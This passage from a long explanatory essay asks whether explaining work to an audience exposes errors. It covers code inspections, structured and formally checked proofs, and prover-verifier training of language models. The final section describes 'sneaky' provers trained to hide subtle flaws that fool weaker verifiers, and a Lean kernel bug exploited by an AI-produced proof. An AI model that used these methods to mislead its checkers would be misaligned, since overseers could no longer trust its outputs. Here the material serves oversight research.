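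The seven developers also thought aloud as if the researcher were a new teammate, and the researcher asked them questions. One worked this way on a slow web page for 32 minutes without solving the problem. Programmers may not recall sessions like that when asked whether talking helps. However, nobody in the study worked in silence, so the study can't show whether talking made a difference.

No published controlled trial seems to have compared programmers explaining real bugs to a duck with programmers rereading their code for the same length of time. The programmer who posts as combinatorics looked for academic or industry studies of the technique and found none. The robot duck experiment described earlier used puzzles and had no group that worked silently. *A duck robot for triggering an intervention for self-problem solving*, by Kurata, Shiraga and colleagues, describes a duck that estimates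 how confused a programmer is from typing, eye movements and emotions, then makes listening noises when the programmer pauses. The design concerns when a listener should respond, not whether explaining finds more bugs than rereading.

### Hearing someone else explain the work

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal way to check programs before testing them on a computer. The team usually has four people: a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. They study the material separately and then meet to look for errors.

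At a meeting about a design, a "reader", usually the coder, paraphrases the design and says how they will implement it. The reader has to cover every piece of logic and follow every branch at least once. When someone recognizes an error, the moderator writes it down and leaves the solution for later. If the designer is also the coder, a programmer from a similar project takes the coder's role. In later versions of the method, the reader of a finished program is also someone other than its author.

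This reverses the rubber duck method, because the author listens while someone else explains. An author who explains their own code may repeat the assumption that caused the mistake, whereas another reader works only from the code or design. In the temperature example, a reader might say, "This returns the warmest temperature, or zero if they're all below zero," and the author would hear a condition they never intended.

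Fagan reported that inspections of a 4,439-statement program at the insurance company Aetna found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and none appeared in six months of use. Inspections therefore caught 82% of the errors found by then, though the program may have contained others.

In a separate IBM comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that had gone through a *walkthrough*, a less formal review usually led by the author. Who was explaining can't account for the whole difference, because inspections, unlike walkthroughs, also had trained moderators, follow-up checks and lists of common errors. One question on Fagan's design checklist was whether counts start correctly at 0 or 1. Although "best" is not a count, someone with that question in mind might stop at line 2 of the temperature function without explaining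 anything.

The paper warns that IBM's results can't represent every situation. Fagan later had a commercial interest in the method. *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) identifies him as president of Michael Fagan Associates and lists improving the "Fagan Defect-Free Process" among his interests.

### Whether the author or the audience finds the errors

Fagan's totals do not separate errors that programmers noticed in their own code from errors that other people pointed out. *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook by Glenford Myers and colleagues, describes an inspection in which programmers narrate their own code, statement by statement, while the others ask questions. It says that the programmer, rather than the rest of the team, will probably find many of the errors that come up during the narration. Rubber ducking is supposed to have this effect, but the textbook gives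 no count of who found what.

In the textbook's 2004 edition, Myers, Sandler and colleagues describe *desk checking*, in which one person reads through a program, as relatively unproductive for most people. Together, the two claims suggest that explaining code to an audience works better than rereading it alone. But they also attribute the advantage of inspections over desk checking to the involvement of people other than the program's author, so some of the benefit may come from the audience's own reading and questions.

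A team can follow a few test cases through the code by hand, but according to Purdue University course notes on the textbook, questioning the programmer reveals more errors than the test cases do in most inspections. For walkthroughs, *The Art of Software Testing* suggests inviting both a highly experienced programmer and a new one, who has a fresh and unbiased outlook. It does not compare how many errors each helps to find.

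The textbook warns that an inspection will be ineffective if the programmer sees it as a personal attack and becomes defensive. This fits the earlier finding that people who have taken a stand put their effort into defending it. Fagan likewise insisted that managers never use inspection results to judge a programmer's performance.

Myers also had 59 experienced professionals test the same small program using seven methods, as reported in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978). The walkthrough and inspection method found errors about as well as methods that involved running the program. Considering both cost and errors found, the best methods had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings. Since everyone tested the same program, the experiment measured how well people find errors in someone else's code, not their own.

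Evidence also conflicts on whether the meeting matters. IfSQ's *Developers find the majority of defects when preparing for code reviews* summarizes a study of 13 reviews at AT&T, in which people found 90% of the defects while preparing and about 10% in the meeting. Fagan reported that preparation turned up far fewer errors than the meeting did. This may be partly because he wanted people to use preparation mainly to understand the program. If the AT&T participants prepared by reading alone, silent reading found most of the defects there.

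### Authors who annotate their code before a review

The most direct field data on code authors come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product over ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes the results from 2,500 reviews. Smart Bear Software, which sold the reviewing tool Cisco used, analyzed the data, so its conclusions call for some caution.

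In about 15% of the reviews, the authors had added comments for the reviewers before the review began, which Smart Bear calls "author preparation". Reviewers found hardly any defects in this code, and Smart Bear considered two opposite explanations. Authors might have found and fixed their own mistakes while writing the comments. Or the comments might have made reviewers less critical, so that they checked whether the code did what the author said without questioning whether it should do that.

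Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had been finding their own mistakes. In many cases, reviewers had argued with the comments or considered effects elsewhere in the code. This is evidence that the comments did not stop reviewers from thinking, but it doesn't show that authors had found any mistakes. Authors were not randomly assigned to write comments, so careful programmers might be more likely to write them and also make fewer mistakes. Authors might also have commented more often on certain kinds of changes.

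In *Research Proposal #1*, Conley proposed studying the effect further. He quotes Jason Cohen, who ran the Cisco study, describing author preparation as a process in which authors guide reviewers through the changes and defend the reasons for them. Cohen's theory is that this makes authors rethink the changes and so find more of their own mistakes. But someone defending a change may be justifying it more than checking it. The number of defects that reviewers find can't show which is happening, because it falls both when authors fix mistakes before the review and when reviewers miss them. Researchers would need to compare the number of errors in the code before the author wrote the comments with the number in the version the author submitted.

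## Errors found when mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from axioms or from results it has already checked. It is an extreme kind of audience because it applies the rules perfectly but never supplies a step that the author left out. It does not lose concentration or get swayed by the author's comments, as a colleague reviewing code may, or by confident wording, as a language model trained to judge solutions can be.

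### What happens when a step is false

Mathematicians call rewriting a proof in such a language *formalizing* it. Two widely used systems are Lean and Isabelle/HOL. The author defines the objects, or takes their definitions from a shared library, and states the theorem with all its assumptions. They then build the proof step by step, while the software displays the available facts and the *goal*, which is what they still have to prove. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this kind of checking "hyper-literal and remorseless".

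Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even. The author defines "even" to mean twice some whole number. The author then knows that m = 2j and n = 2k for some whole numbers j and k, and must find a whole number r for which m + n = 2r. The author chooses r = j + k, and simple algebra finishes the proof.

Suppose the author wrongly believes that the sum of two odd numbers is odd. Given m = 2j + 1 and n = 2k + 1, the author must find an integer r for which 2j + 2k + 2 = 2r + 1. The left side is even and the right side is odd, so the software rejects any r the author offers. In the false proof that 2 = 1, the author would get stuck at the cancelling step, because the rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero.

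Authors also get stuck on true steps, because they left out a detail or the library lacks a theorem they need. The checker rejects the step either way, and the author has to work out why. An author who is sure of a step can mark it as unproved and carry on, but the gap stays on record until someone fills it.

### Lamport's curious child

Mathematicians can get some of this discipline without a computer. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport works on algorithms in which several processes run at once. Proofs about these algorithms involve many small details, and when he wrote them in ordinary prose, he could not be sure he had checked every detail. He therefore began writing *structured proofs*, which consist of numbered steps, each with a stated reason. If a reason is not obvious, the author expands it into a smaller structured proof.

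In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) advises authors to imagine a curious child beside them who asks "Why?" after every assertion. He demonstrates this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook that a function is increasing on an interval if its derivative is positive throughout that interval. Spivak's proof takes two points a and b in the interval, with a less than b. By the mean value theorem, the derivative at some point between a and b equals the function's average slope from a to b. Since the derivative is positive, the function is higher at b than at a.

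When Lamport split Spivak's proof into steps, he could not justify the first step, choosing two points a and b in the interval, because the book's definition allows an interval to contain only one point, or none. Spivak also did not explain why comparing a and b was enough to prove the theorem. Starting the proof by noting that it is enough to consider any two such points fixes both problems. The imagined child then asks why the mean value theorem applies. The theorem requires the function to be continuous, which follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier that Spivak did not mention.

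These are gaps rather than errors, since Spivak's theorem is true. But Lamport argues that any gap could hide an error, and that authors miss gaps because they want to confirm what they already believe. He thinks the detail in a proof written for someone else should depend on how much the reader knows, so a beginning student needs more than a mathematician. When authors are checking a theorem for themselves, he thinks they should add detail wherever they have the slightest doubt.

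Lamport also describes an error in a well-known topology textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which he could rediscover only by writing a structured proof. A mathematician later emailed him to say he had tried the same thing and hadn't found the error. Lamport asked to see the attempt, and the mathematician found the error while typing up his handwritten proof to send. Lamport points out that the mathematician had to rewrite the proof for another reader before he saw the error.

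This is one of the clearest accounts of someone finding a specific error while preparing an explanation. But the mathematician knew there was an error to find, had already spent time on the proof, and was writing to an expert. He might have found it by copying out the proof for himself. Lamport says that structured proofs make eliminating errors possible, "not inevitable".

In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport tried to estimate how common such errors are, using 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman wrote of published papers. Bergman had read the papers unusually carefully. From his reviews, Lamport judged that 17 of the papers contained a serious error in work the author had believed to be correct. He has since cited this as evidence that about a third of all published mathematics papers contain significant errors, but the sample includes only papers that one person reviewed.

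### An inequality in the wrong direction

In 2014, mathematicians on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics could not name a convincing case in which formalizing a proof had exposed a significant error. Chow (2020) could point to some in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*.

One case concerns the Morse lemma, a result about hyperbolic spaces, which are curved so that triangles are thin. It states that a path that is roughly as short as possible stays close to the shortest route between its endpoints, and that the maximum distance between them does not depend on the path's length. In 2013, Vladimir Shchur published a proof of a formula for that distance. Sébastien Gouëzel later found a gap in the proof while building a library about these spaces in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Gouëzel and Shchur explain the problem in *A Corrected Quantitative Version of the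 Morse Lemma* (2018).

Shchur had written that a sum was at most 1, the area under the curve e^(−t) from zero to infinity. Each term of the sum is the area of a rectangle as tall as the curve at the rectangle's left edge. Since the curve falls from left to right, the rectangles extend above it, and their total area can be more than 1. For example, a single rectangle from 0 to 2 has a height of 1 and an area of 2. The claim would have been true if the heights had come from the right edges, which may help explain why it looked plausible.

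Gouëzel and Shchur repaired the proof of the theorem by replacing the faulty step with a more complicated argument, and Gouëzel formalized the new proof. They also reduced the constant in the formula from about 37,700 to 92. They largely credit formalization for this reduction, because they could tighten one part of the proof and use the software to check whether the rest still worked.

Formalizing also revealed that one supporting lemma is true only if the ends of the path are far enough apart, a condition that most texts overlook. The omission had not affected results that rely on the lemma, because the condition holds whenever mathematicians use it.

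### A separate floor in every direction

In the second case, the published theorem was false. It concerned the two Higgs doublet model, which extends the standard theory of particle physics. Physicists need to know whether the model's potential, which gives the energy of its fields, is *stable*, meaning that it never falls below some fixed value. In *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (2006), Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues gave a condition they believed was equivalent to stability.

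In any given direction, the potential is rJ₂ + r²J₄, where r measures the size of the fields and J₂ and J₄ are numbers that depend on the direction. The condition requires that in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This guarantees that the potential has a lowest value in each direction. But stability requires a single lower bound for all directions, and one may not exist.

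Joseph Tooby-Smith found an error in a paper on the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential while formalizing it in Lean. He writes in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) that he had expected a routine exercise and chose the paper partly because an error seemed unlikely. He constructed a potential that meets the paper's stability condition in every direction but is unstable. In one direction, both J₂ and J₄ are zero, so the potential is flat. In directions closer and closer to that one, the potential's lowest value falls without limit, reaching about −100 at an angle of 0.1 radians and about −10,000 at 0.01 radians.

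The paper's main theorem about stability was therefore wrong. Tooby-Smith proved a correct condition, which uses the same number for every direction. He expects the error to have little effect on other research, because it concerns only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the r² part of the potential.

Tooby-Smith believes the error he found is the first non-trivial one in a physics paper to be discovered through formalization. A possible earlier case comes from Paulson (2020), who, replying to Chow, described a significant error that one of his own postdocs had found in "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies", a paper with nearly a thousand citations. Tooby-Smith also worries that many other physics papers contain errors, since the paper he checked was one of the first that anyone had tried to formalize. That is a reason to check more of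 them, though one paper is little evidence of how common such errors are.

### Who found the errors

Formalization has also exposed an error as small as a missing symbol. According to the Czech newspaper article *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se dala opravit* (Lidovky.cz), Antoine Chambert-Loir noticed in 2024 that Norbert Roby had failed to copy a symbol from one line to another in a 1965 proof. The proof was invalid, but a later proof of the same result was sound, so the work that relied on that result was safe.

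In all three cases, Gouëzel, Tooby-Smith and Chambert-Loir found the flaw while restating someone else's work, like the reader in a code inspection. These cases are strong evidence that translating a proof for a strict audience exposes errors, but weaker evidence that authors would find their own errors this way. They probably would, because the checker would reject errors of the same kind whoever formalized the proof. But nobody in these cases compared formalizing a proof with rereading it for the same number of hours, and formalizing usually takes much longer than reading.

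An anecdote from Kevin Buzzard, who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, suggests that ordinary reading is not enough to catch errors. In a passage quoted by skybrian, he describes having AI models write an exposition of some classic papers, which he then read himself without noticing that one of its claims was false. He passed it to a team with an AI formalization tool, and they found the mistake and gave a counterexample.

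### What a checker cannot catch

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They should write that for every number there is a larger p for which p *and* p + 2 are prime. If they write "or" instead of "and", the statement follows easily from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a correct proof of this much weaker statement, and the author might mistakenly announce a proof of the original one.

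Definitions can go wrong in the same way. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how AI helped formalize most of a topology textbook in 24 days. All 806 results have complete proofs, even though some of the definitions were too weak. No theorem was wrong, because extra assumptions in the theorems made up for the weak definitions. The checker would have accepted any logically valid proof, whether or not its assumptions were the ones a topologist had in mind.

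The formal proof may also differ from the one people read. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a written proof and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that the Lean code is not a faithful translation. For example, it often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change than the written proof does. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct, and a mathematician who trusts a step in the paper because "Lean checked it" could still be relying on a hidden error. Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

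People have to check the theorem statements, but there are ways to make this easier. In *Updates*, GasStationManager (2026) recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder, where human experts can approve them and software can confirm that the proofs match. Tooby-Smith made little use of AI and points out that people wrote and checked all of his formal statements, which makes it more likely that the statements mean what he intended.

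Checkers occasionally have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. As Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes, the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and a second, independent checker also accepted it. Kumar discovered the problem when he reviewed the disproof and found that the same method could prove a plainly false statement. The Lean team soon fixed the bug, and has also fixed another that Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported in September. Such bugs are a much smaller worry when several different checkers agree and people have examined the statement.

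### Testing the proof and testing the author

STOC uses explanation for a different purpose. It requires author videos for its 2027 conference to test the authors. Each video lasts 20 to 30 minutes and covers the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. The presenter must appear on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or organize the talk, but not to give it.

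The rule is a response to papers that people produce with AI but do not understand. The STOC program committee says it worries about conference talks where speakers cannot answer basic questions about their own papers. It describes the new policies as experiments.

A recording is an imperfect test of this because nobody can interrupt it to ask why a step holds, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote. A live conversation with persistent questions would probably reveal more, but would be hard to arrange for every submission to a large conference.

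A proof can pass formal checking even if its author cannot explain it in the video, and the reverse can also happen. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean code, and that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof within about a day. But Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes his warning that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He might have struggled to explain those parts in a video, even though the proof is correct.

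People can formally check a proof without fully understanding it. Johan Commelin's team did this with a theorem by Peter Scholze, who still had small doubts about his own proof. Lean (2026) describes how the team used the software to work through the proof, which they verified and simplified with only minor corrections.

People can also explain a mistaken argument clearly. Maniatis and his co-authors knew their subject well and could probably have given a clear talk on why their condition guaranteed stability. Checking the potential in every direction sounds thorough, and Tooby-Smith found no sign in 20 years of literature that anyone had noticed the mistake.

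## Training language models to write solutions that weaker models can check

Proof checkers can read only formal proofs. Language models mostly write ordinary prose, and the people and programs that check it make mistakes. Since 2021, researchers have trained models to write solutions for a less capable model, which judges whether they are correct. They call this a *prover-verifier game*, where the *prover* is the author and the *verifier* is the audience.

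This training can make solutions easier for a weaker audience to judge, but these experiments provide little evidence on whether it also helps the author find hidden errors.

### A prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the method for yes-or-no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They rewarded the verifier for giving the right answer, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that was right. When the right answer is "yes", both do best if the prover sends good evidence. When it is "no", the prover has to mislead the verifier, which gives the verifier practice at rejecting bad evidence.

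One task used pictures made of 10 rows of 10 red and blue squares, each picture containing a plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was a particular color, but it could examine only part of each picture, so it needed the prover to send a location. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if it was the right color. If not, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier examined that patch and answered "no". The method relies on tasks like this, where checking a claim is easier than working out the answer.

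The researchers then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. They also searched by computer for messages that would fool it. The verifier still rejected essentially every false claim. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer accepted every false claim.

Anil and colleagues also worked out whether the prover or the verifier should choose its strategy first. If the prover goes first, the verifier can learn to exploit any difference between the prover's messages for "yes" questions and those for "no" questions, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier goes first, it can adopt a rule that no false message satisfies, provided such a rule exists. The prover then does best by sending real evidence whenever there is some. They proved that in this version, the stable outcomes are exactly those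 in which the verifier can be convinced of every true claim and no false one. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question, because otherwise it could, in theory, adopt the rule "always give the answer to this question" and ignore the prover.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school math problems with known answers, and the prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. They instructed the prover either to explain a correct solution in detail (the helpful role) or to "introduce a subtle flaw" that changed the answer, without pointing it out (the "sneaky" role).

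Each round of training had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. It learned to give the correct solution in a pair a higher score than the incorrect one.
2. They had the prover solve a separate set of problems, choosing its role at random each time. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards.

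For the next round, the researchers added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted training with fresh copies of both models. Each round therefore trained the verifier on more of the mistakes that had fooled earlier verifiers.

The reward depended on both the verifier's score and the final answer. For each problem, the researchers compared a solution's score with the average for the prover's other attempts in the same role. A below-average score always earned −1. For an above-average score, the reward was the difference between the score and the average, made negative if the answer did not suit the role. The table shows the rewards for four invented solutions with an average score of 0.5.

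| Verifier's score | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wrong | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | right | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets the lowest reward for the convincing wrong solution. It also does poorly with the correct solution that has a score of 0, so it has to be convincing as well as right.

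Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave more weight to whether the answer suited the role, but it worked less well. They think the two roles developed different writing styles, which let the verifier recognize the sneaky prover without checking the math. Even with the reward in the table, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round. By the last round, the small model did little better than chance, so the later verifiers probably had to rely more on the content of the solutions.

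### What counts as checkable

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Let π(x) be the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

- *Completeness*: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same kind as the helpful one, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

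They proved that an ideal version of their game is stable exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of any real model. In practice, they looked for a helpful prover that was usually right and a verifier that was hard to fool with a limited amount of training.

"Correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one, so a solution with a bad step can still count as correct, for example if two mistakes cancel out. Even a perfectly sound verifier could therefore accept a solution with a hidden error.

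### Forty-five seconds to judge a solution

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It reached high accuracy, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed a similar risk for a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training rewards only the outcome, that reasoning may drift away from readable English.

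To test how well people could judge the solutions, the researchers recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds per solution. The contractors had to decide whether the whole solution was valid without using scratch paper or a calculator, and they were not told whether their judgments were correct. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

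People judged solutions from the correctness-only prover less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the original model, before training. Accuracy fell most on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a reader most needs to notice mistakes. With the helpful prover from the game, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) concludes that training a model to write for weak models also made its text easier for people to evaluate.

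The helpful prover was less accurate than the correctness-only one, by about 60% to 80% according to a later paper. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. They think their experiment may overstate it, because a model could solve a problem in whatever way works best and then write a separate explanation. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

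The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own failures, so they resemble hidden errors more closely than flaws inserted on purpose would. However, the main results combine people's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from catching more mistakes. The time limit also matters, because someone with ten minutes might have worked through a long solution that looked hopeless in 45 seconds.

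### Flaws that became harder to see

The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle over the rounds. In one late example, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25, which it rounds up to 4 gallons, so each person pays $100. The division should give 2.875, which rounds up to 3 gallons, or $75 each. The rest of the reasoning is sound. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still scored very low. This suggests that the flaws became confined to fewer places.

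Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on, but this result is less reliable. It comes from an earlier pilot study, which they describe as potentially flawed. Only ten people took part. They had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have hidden some of the decline, but tiredness could have caused it. The main study did not include sneaky solutions.

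### How much weaker the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used for its initial training. The game worked when this was between about 1/1000 and 1/60 of the computing power used for the prover's.

With a verifier of 1/10,000, training became unstable and the provers were weak and hard to follow. In one problem from this run, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45, but the solution begins with repeated promises to define some useful concepts and concludes that he "paid a total of 385 dollars". The researchers suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check anything.

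Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's computing power resisted every attack the researchers tried, while those with 1/1000 needed several more rounds.

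This is some of the most direct evidence for using a less capable audience, since the same method worked with a weaker verifier and failed with an equal one. But it has two weaknesses. The researchers tuned the mix of training material for the 1/1000-size verifier and reused it for the other sizes, which may have put the largest and smallest verifiers at a disadvantage. And their test of whether people could follow the solutions written for an equal verifier comes from the flawed pilot study.

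In this game, a weaker verifier may work better because its mistakes differ more from the prover's. That has little to do with how explaining to a beginner is supposed to help a person, which is by making them spell out more steps.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a *solver* only to get right answers, then stopped training it and trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

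Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly, but Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, so a model can be checkable even if it gets some problems wrong.

On a test of 1,024 grade-school math problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator. Kim and Lee's version of the original game, with a single prover, got 22.3%. The translator barely lowered accuracy, but this was almost guaranteed because its instructions included the solver's answer and told it to repeat that answer. It did so 99.8% of the time.

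The original game may also reduce accuracy less than the figure of 22.3% suggests. Kim and Lee used different models and training methods from Kirchner and colleagues. They note that their single prover had to write its explanation without reasoning about the problem first, which may have been another main reason for its low accuracy.

As evidence that the method improves checkability, Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the translations looked shorter and better organized. They did not test whether people could judge the translations more easily.

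One of the paper's examples suggests that a shorter solution is not always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation has two steps, 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, followed by the answer, 168. It leaves out the final sum, 42 + 126, which the solver had included. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but ends with the answer 126.

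Every calculation shown in the two translations is correct. A reader has to remember that the question asks for the total to reject the sneaky one, and has to do the missing sum themselves to accept the faithful one. In this one example, training against a weaker audience removed a step that a beginner would want to see.

### A penalty for a convincing wrong answer

If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee designed their reward to discourage it from doing so too persuasively. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version gets a reward of −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores below average. A version that keeps the answer and scores above average gets its rescaled score as the reward if the solver was right, and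 the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

The table shows the rewards for four invented translations that all keep the solver's answer.

| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the most convincing translation loses seven times as much as the one just above average. But both lose less than the two unconvincing translations, which lose 2 each. This always happens with four versions, because a rescaled score can't be higher than about 1.7. The reward therefore discourages the translator from arguing strongly for a wrong answer, but does not encourage it to make the error obvious.

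The faithful translator is also never told whether the solver's answer is right, so it could write less persuasively about wrong answers only by detecting signs that they were wrong. Kim and Lee did not test for this form of error detection, but it would be worth testing.

### Rewarding a solution that another model can use

Other researchers reward a model when another model can use its reasoning to reach the right answer, instead of having that second model judge the reasoning. In Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues' *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters writes a solution to a math problem. The researchers cut the solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and a model with 3 billion parameters tries to finish it. The larger model gets a reward if the smaller model reaches the right answer, and a reward one-tenth as large if its own answer is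 right.

This training did not produce a legibility tax in the main experiment. On a standard set of 500 math problems, the author got 77.0% right, compared with 76.2% for a model trained only on its own answers. When each model solved every problem 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer, the scores were 84.2% and 82.2%. The results were mixed when the author came from another model family, Llama. Its average accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% for answer-only training, but its most common answers were more accurate.

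Halving the reader's size barely changed the author's accuracy at solving problems, which was 77.6% with the smaller reader and 77.0% with the usual one. Accuracy fell to 74.0% with a 3-billion-parameter reader from a different model family than the author. This comparison does not measure how easily a reader can check the author's work.

A reader can also succeed for reasons other than a clear explanation. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) examined how models use part of another model's reasoning. On problems from a difficult math competition, models that had to answer immediately usually got the answer right only once the reasoning already contained it, while models that could continue the reasoning often got it right before that point. A capable reader might even ignore a bad step and solve the problem on its own, and the model that wrote the flawed solution would still earn a reward.

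In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a teacher model both a problem and its correct solution, and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. The teacher received a higher reward when a student model, after reading the explanation, assigned a higher probability to the correct solution. On its own, this would reward the teacher for simply repeating the solution, so they added a penalty for steps to which the student would assign a low probability given only the problem and the explanation so far.

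That penalty resembles a beginner's objection to a skipped step. Students trained on the explanations averaged 49.5% on three tests of math and science, compared with 46.6% for students trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. But the teacher starts with the correct solution, so explaining it can't expose a wrong answer of the teacher's own. The student that judged the explanations was also about the same size as the teacher.

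*Allspark* (2026) has a teacher and a student take turns adding to the same piece of reasoning, and rewards the teacher only when the student ends with the right answer. The student used in training is a copy of the teacher from before training began, so again it is not a weaker model.

### Whether usable reasoning is easier to check

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning that helps a weaker model is also easier for such a model to check. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave two much smaller models increasingly long portions of the correct ones. One of the 12 models scored well if the small models often reached the right answer from these portions of its reasoning.

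More accurate models tended to help the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th out of 12 at helping the small models. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate models, ranked first.

The researchers then asked small models to judge whether pieces of reasoning were correct. Some pieces contained natural mistakes. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and changed the rest to match. For math, the small models raised fewer false alarms and tended to catch more mistakes when the reasoning came from a model that had scored well on the first test. For logic puzzles from a law school admissions test, they also raised fewer false alarms with such reasoning but caught no more mistakes.

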